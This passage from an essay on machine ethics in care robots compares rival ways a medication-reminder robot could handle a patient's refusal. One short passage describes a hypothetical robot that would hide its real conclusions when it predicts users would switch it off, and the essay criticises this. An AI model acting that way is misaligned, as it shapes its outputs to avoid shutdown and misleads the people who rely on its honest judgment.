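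GenEth also detects when an ethicist gives opposite answers to two cases with the same profile. This would happen if an ethicist entered EthEl's religious patient and its rumour patient with only harm, benefit and a fixed autonomy score. The obvious repair would be to add a feature for the patient's reasons, but the robot would still have to find out what those reasons are, and GenEth doesn't address that problem of perception. The Andersons likewise keep time and probability out of the principle. They think these affect the values of the features, and that other parts of the system should work them out, as EthEl's clock does.

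The Andersons tested GenEth with a variant of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions and compared their answers with the program's. The questions came from four domains: medication reminding, reconsidering treatment (the MedEthEx dilemma), search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on each question.

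The 88% agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, and one of them disagreed on 7 of the 28 questions, the most of anyone. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, which the program was bound to get right by the project's standards. Agreement on those shows that other ethicists share the verdicts used to train the program, a useful check that MedEthEx lacked. Only the other 40%, about 11 questions, test whether the principle extends correctly to new cases. The Andersons expected a better score if they reworded the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That might remove some misunderstandings, but it would also tell the ethicists which features the Andersons consider relevant.

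The ethicists disagreed with the program most about reconsidering treatment. The Andersons say a machine is less likely to work in that domain because the domain is so ethically sensitive, and that medication reminding is among the domains better suited to machines. Yet EthEl's original principle came from the treatment dilemma. GenEth gives medication reminding its own cases and principle, so the analogy between notifying and trying again is no longer needed.

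A robot with many possible actions also needs a way to rank them. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) proposes that the robot compare its actions in pairs, sort them by ethical preference, and choose one from the top group. The paper applies this method even to whether the robot should be fully awake or asleep, since staying awake uses energy and shortens the robot's life.

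Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) put this into practice in their eldercare robots, with seven duties and six possible actions. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, show the procedure in a set of slides. The robot turns its perceptions into a table that scores every action on every duty, then uses the principle to choose the ethically preferable action. Its perceptions include "refused medication" and "ignored warning", so it can evidently detect when a patient has refused a drug and then ignored a warning. A warning is much closer to trying again than an email is, because it goes to the patient, who can still change his mind. If the robot also tells him that the overseer will hear about his refusal, he has a chance to speak to the overseer first.

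## Rival answers: welfare alone, weighted duties, or autonomy first

Some critics of the Andersons think the patient's welfare should decide every case. Others keep the three duties but combine them by arithmetic. A third group would let the patient's choices prevail in many cases where EthEl emails the overseer.

### Welfare alone

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that people have one overriding duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, which means securing enough of it but not necessarily the most. On its view, machines have the same duties as people, so a care robot has only this one. Welfare here means happiness, as it did in Jeremy, the Andersons' early utilitarian program.

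HedonMed, the robot that the paper imagines, treats serving a patient's welfare as enough to respect his autonomy. This still gives autonomy some weight, because feeling in control of one's life is a large part of living well. HedonMed could therefore agree with EthEl in many cases. It would let a patient skip a drug that only makes him more comfortable if reporting the refusal would upset him more than the drug would help, and it would report the refusal if he was about to come to serious harm. Unlike MedEthEx, it could also consider how likely he is to change his mind.

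Ross thought the basic duties were self-evident, like the axioms of geometry. The paper treats them as rules of thumb that societies developed because following them usually makes people happier. It relies on the English philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that people should follow such rules when they are short of time or information, and calculate consequences when they are not. Likewise, if HedonMed couldn't finish its calculation in time, it would act on a rule, keep calculating, and drop the rule's answer once it had a better one.

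The paper makes an important mistake in describing EthEl as adding up its scores, because the Andersons' clauses never add the duties together. When a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds, addition gives –2 – 2 + 2 = –2 for accepting the decision and +2 + 2 – 1 = +3 for trying again. It therefore favors trying again, while the ethicists would accept the refusal.

The religious refusal is also the hardest case for HedonMed. Another attempt to persuade the patient would irritate him a little and have some chance of saving his life, so a welfare calculation will nearly always favour it. It might even favour hiding the antibiotic in his food, provided that he never found out. A defender could reply that the patient would be miserable if he found out, but on that account the deception is wrong only if he does. The paper says in a note that it will not address how far a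 machine's decisions must agree with a patient's religious views, so it sets aside the case that most clearly separates its theory from the Andersons'.

The paper's standard for enough welfare is also a problem. The paper calls an action adequate if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. Taken literally, this could rule out everything EthEl can do, since a reminder annoys the patient, an email upsets him and saying nothing leaves him ill. In the paper's own example, a doctor leaves Paul in mild pain because Peter needs the same medication to survive. That is surely right, but it also breaks the rule, because it makes Paul less happy.

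HedonMed would also predict how people would react to its decisions, and would withhold any that seemed so inhumane that its users would switch it off. The paper presents this as a way of keeping the machine consistent with its culture. This might worry a patient, because he couldn't tell whether the robot was giving its real conclusion or one it expected people to tolerate.

None of this would matter soon, since the paper accepts that the technology doesn't exist and recommends rules like EthEl's until it does. A more concrete welfare robot is the Utilibot, a design by Christopher Cloos that Misselhorn describes in *Machine Ethics in Care* (2024). It would look after a single user, track his pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs, and learn how changes in his home affect his health. It could detect an approaching heart attack and call for help. Misselhorn objects that it would record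 and pass on highly sensitive data, and that the design doesn't address privacy. A robot of this kind would keep a refusal confidential only if disclosing it would be bad for the patient's health.

### Weighted duties

Pontier and Hoorn keep the Andersons' three duties and give each a fixed weight: 1 for autonomy, 0.74 for nonmaleficence and 0.52 for beneficence. They multiply each action's score on a duty by that duty's weight, add the results and choose the action with the higher total. This makes it easy to see how much each duty contributes and whether a decision was close. The method also handles in-between scores without new clauses, which would suit a robot whose scores change by the hour.

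The weights alone give the expected answer in five of Pontier and Hoorn's six test cases. They fail in the case where a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds, because trying again scores 0.76 and accepting the refusal scores –0.26. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives an action 2 extra points if it fully respects autonomy.

Better weights would not have helped. Call the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy n, b and a. In the religious refusal, the duty differences in favour of accepting are –4, –4 and +3, so accepting wins only if

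3a > 4(n + b)

In the case of the patient who denies that he has cancer, the differences in favour of trying again are +2, +2 and –2, so trying again wins only if

n + b > a

If n + b is greater than a, then 4(n + b) is greater than 4a. The first condition would then require 3a to be greater than 4a, which is impossible when the weight a is positive. Pontier and Hoorn's scores are half the Andersons', but halving every score leaves both conditions unchanged.

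The Andersons had said that fixed weights could not express how the duties relate, and these two cases prove it for their scale. Between the cancer case and the religious case, the differences in harm and benefit double, while the difference in autonomy grows only from 2 to 3, so no fixed set of weights fits both. But this result depends on the scale. Pontier and Hoorn's 2 extra points have the same effect as scoring a fully autonomous refusal +6 on the Andersons' scale, where the maximum is +2. With their extra rule, they therefore treat this kind of refusal as far more important than the original scores allowed.

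With that rule, the program accepts all nine possible fully autonomous refusals, as MedEthEx does. For the other nine refusals, the published weights give these totals, calculated as the score for trying again minus the score for accepting. A positive total means the doctor should try again.

| | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Large benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | –1.00 | –0.48 | +0.04 |
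| Some harm | –0.26 | +0.26 | +0.78 |
| Severe harm | +0.48 | +1.00 | +1.52 |

The program differs from MedEthEx in one case, where a refusal brings some harm but no loss of benefit. The program accepts the refusal, while MedEthEx and the ethicists would have the doctor try again. Pontier and Hoorn set out to model the ethicists' consensus, but this case was not among their six tests. To match the consensus here, the program would have to give nonmaleficence more weight than autonomy. Pontier and Hoorn had given autonomy the highest weight because they considered it the most important duty.

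Pontier and Hoorn suggest that most laypeople might question the patient's refusal in the religious case, and that pressure from a religious leader might make it less than fully autonomous. They also acknowledge that a fully autonomous request for euthanasia would get the same scores, although active euthanasia is illegal in many countries. This is a good objection to the scoring. A patient who refuses a drug asks the doctor to leave him alone, whereas euthanasia requires her to act. The scale doesn't distinguish the two because it treats failing to prevent harm like causing it.

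METHAD (2022), a later clinical system described by Meier, Hein and colleagues, combines the principles through a network rather than by simple addition. Facts about the patient, such as whether he can make his own decisions, feed into nodes for beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy. Each node adds up its weighted inputs, and an S-shaped function converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The nodes pass their values along further weighted connections, and this repeats until the network settles. METHAD recommends the treatment if the output is at least 0.5.

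A genetic algorithm sets the weights. It starts with random guesses, keeps those closest to the human ethicists' answers, and recombines and mutates them over many generations. In one published example, a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment. METHAD's output first rises sharply because the medical benefit is large, then falls once the patient's full capacity to decide takes effect, and the final recommendation is to leave him untreated. The proof about fixed weights doesn't apply to METHAD, because the S-shaped function and the repeated steps let one factor change how much another counts.

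METHAD's recommendations matched the ethicists' in 92% of its training cases but only 75% of its test cases. Its database held 69 cases, and Meier and colleagues say it would need hundreds more. They expect such systems to support human judgment for the foreseeable future. Disagreement in one case out of four may be tolerable in an adviser that its user can ignore, but it would be a poor record for a robot that sends the email itself. The Andersons' clauses are also easier to check, because a reader can see which minimum decided a case.

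### Autonomy first

In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Sorell and Draper (2014) rank autonomy above safety for older people who are frail but can make their own decisions. They developed their framework for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot robot as a home companion. Their list of values also includes independence, enablement, privacy and social connectedness, but autonomy normally takes priority when these values conflict.

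The main argument for putting autonomy first is that an older person is no less an adult than a younger one. A forgetful or immobile 40-year-old may make his own mistakes, and nobody reports him to his family for it. Anyone who wants to treat a 75-year-old differently must point to something about being older that makes her less able to run her life, and physical frailty isn't enough. On this view, if she would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, the robot should let her get up without one and let her switch off its prompts to use it.

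They apply this to medication. A sensor that detects an untaken tablet should alert the user, not a remote carer, and leave her free to take it or not. More generally, a robot should not normally report information about her to outsiders without her permission. Privacy supports autonomy because people who are unobserved can find out what they can still manage and plan accordingly. By the same reasoning, a patient could presumably turn off EthEl's reminders.

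Sorell and Draper differ most from the Andersons over moderate harm. On the Andersons' principle, any harm is enough to challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous. Their later rule for medication reminders goes further. According to Misselhorn, it makes notifying preferable whenever its difference on harm is at least 1, whatever the difference on autonomy. Sorell and Draper would let the patient's choice prevail even over harm that is "not-so-minor but tolerable and survivable". If missing a drug means a painful week, EthEl reports the refusal, but a robot following Sorell and Draper's view would not.

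They accept that autonomy can be overridden when respecting it would threaten the user's life or physical well-being, and that a robot may sometimes report a fall against the user's wishes. If a user orders a lifting robot to drop him from a balcony, they say the robot should refuse, partly because it normally couldn't tell whether the request was competent and autonomous.

A robot that registers only a "no" also has no information about why a patient refuses an antibiotic. If the exception for threats to life covers this case, an autonomy-first robot may report the religious patient, whose refusal the doctor should accept according to MedEthEx. So ranking autonomy first protects patients better than the Andersons' principle when the harm is moderate, but possibly not when their lives are at stake. Reporting the refusal is compatible with accepting it, since the patient remains free to refuse,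 but he may disagree if his doctor arrives to argue with him.

The obvious reply to Sorell and Draper is that a robot's silence can allow easily preventable harm. Suppose a patient stops taking a blood-pressure drug because of a false rumour and has a stroke that leaves him disabled. A single phone call might have corrected his mistake, and he would probably have wanted it. On the Andersons' broad reading of nonmaleficence, the robot shares responsibility for the stroke.

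This is a strong reply, but it supports informing the patient before informing his doctor. The robot can explain what the drug does, ask whether something has worried him, and offer to call someone. Correcting a false belief helps him make his own decision. If he still refuses and the danger is serious, the exception for threats to life and physical well-being applies. The remaining dispute is about the patient who won't listen to a machine, won't let it call anyone, and faces a serious but survivable harm. Sorell and Draper would accept that harm in order to treat him as an adult, which seems defensible if he understands the risk and much less so if he has been misled.

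Consent in advance could settle many of these cases. Sorell and Draper suggest it for rehabilitation robots, where the user agrees on the terms when the robot enters the home. A patient could likewise agree that EthEl will report missed doses of his heart drug but not of his painkiller. The agreement would mean less if a care home made it a condition of admission.

### Learning each patient's values

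Misselhorn wants the robot to learn from the patient how much his autonomy matters to him. She argues against the Andersons that reasonable people, even well-informed and careful ones, weigh values differently, so ethicists have no authority to settle the matter for everyone. If the decision mainly affects the patient, leaving it to a group of experts is paternalistic. The Andersons have more recently tried to add public opinion, but she thinks this would only combine the experts' paternalism with the majority's.

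Misselhorn's alternative starts with a fixed list of values from Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's capability approach, which concerns what people need to be able to do and be in order to flourish. The list includes bodily health and the ability to form one's own idea of a good life. Interviews and focus groups with people who need care would make it more specific. The system would then present each user with everyday conflicts, such as whether it should report his medical status to a hospital, and infer from his choices how he ranks the values. It would keep adjusting this ranking as he accepted or corrected its decisions. She calls the result a "moral avatar", an extension of the user's moral character.

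Unlike EthEl, a robot built on this proposal could have a clue to why the patient refuses. A refusal fits the patient's profile if he has told the system that his faith forbids medication. But if he has always put his health first and suddenly rejects a heart drug, the mismatch suggests that he has misunderstood something. It's only a hint, since illness can change what people value, but it gives the robot a reason to ask him why he is refusing.

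The difficulty comes when the patient's instructions conflict with his profile. Misselhorn says users must be able to override the system at any point if its decisions don't match their values. Suppose the health-conscious patient believes the rumour and tells the robot not to email his doctor. If the robot obeys, he may come to harm that his own values would have led him to avoid. If it sends the email anyway, it puts its model of him above what he is telling it now, which is close to the paternalism the design was meant to prevent. Misselhorn limits the proposal to people without cognitive impairment. Their current instructions should probably prevail, at least once the robot has pointed out the conflict.

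### Public attitudes

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues studied reactions to forcing a patient to take medication, a more extreme response than EthEl's. They first interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about a story in which a robot nurse forcibly medicates a patient. Most reacted with aversion and fear. Many focused so much on the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. Some thought a human nurse would be worse, because she would know what she was doing, but many said a human could at least explain the doctor's reasons.

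In the first of four experiments, 135 visitors to a Finnish library read a story set in 2035. A doctor orders a nurse, human or robot, to make sure an unwilling patient takes a medication that is helpful but not strictly necessary. The nurse either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the doctor. Participants judged forcing the patient more harshly than disobeying the doctor, and they rated a robot that used force about one point lower on a seven-point scale than a human who did. When the nurse respected the refusal, they rated robot and human about the same. The pattern recurred in three more experiments, with 981, 267 and 500 participants, which varied the nurse's competence, whether the patient later died, and whether the supervising doctor was a human or an AI.

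Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, removed the force, which brings their study closer to EthEl. Their 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, read about Lena, a home nurse or nursing robot whose patient refuses a medication because it is unpleasant. Lena explains its effects on the patient's immunity and stamina, then either respects the decision or says that the patient will have to take it. Participants rated her as follows, on scales from 1 to 7:

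| | Lena respects the refusal | Lena rejects the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

People found it more acceptable to respect the refusal, but put slightly more trust in the nurse who didn't. Unlike Laakasuo and colleagues, Soares and colleagues found no extra moral disapproval of the robot. The absence of force may explain the difference, although the studies also used different samples and stories.

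Both studies give some support to autonomy-first designs, but neither tested life-saving drugs or reports to a third party, where the rival theories differ most. It is easier to let a patient refuse a drug that isn't strictly necessary. Participants also trusted a firm nurse slightly more, which suggests that some people want a carer to insist when she thinks they are making a mistake.

### Current care robots

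Older Americans who live alone already use ElliQ, a talking companion robot. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Washington State's Medicaid programme began paying for it in 2026. The robot can keep track of a user's medications and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell, so it has the abilities that create EthEl's dilemma.

Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, has adopted a code of ethics that comes close to Sorell and Draper's position. Under the code, ElliQ may share data only with the user's "explicit and specific permission". During development, the team discussed whether a relative who pays for the robot should have a claim on the data, and decided that the user should control it. If a caregiver suggests a health goal, ElliQ needs the user's agreement before promoting it. Health professionals can set medication instructions only if the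 user connects them to the robot.

Under this code, ElliQ would report a refused drug only if the user had agreed to such reports. The robot should also always act in the user's best interest, and the user's wishes should govern its unprompted recommendations "when possible". The code doesn't specify what happens when a user's wishes endanger him. The company's chief executive and product lead co-wrote the preprint, which analyzes the company's own documents, so it is better evidence of what the makers intend than of how ElliQ behaves in people's homes.

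Sava, a humanoid Pepper robot, is at an earlier stage. Respess, Blalock and Lobaton's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 11 older adults and 9 family care partners tried it for conversation and emotional support. Nearly all of those interviewed thought such robots could relieve loneliness, but many worried about patronising language. For harder decisions, such as when to dispense medication to a patient who hasn't asked for it, the paper proposes a model that weighs the character of the person acting, the action itself and its consequences, and then classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or prohibited.

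Respess and colleagues have in mind people with mild cognitive impairment, a greater decline in thinking and memory than normal ageing explains. Many of them can still decide about their own treatment, but a robot can't assume that a particular patient can, as EthEl does. Sorell and Draper also assume users without such impairment when they rank autonomy above safety, so someone would have to judge whether the patient could make that particular decision before Sava could apply their ranking to a refused pill.
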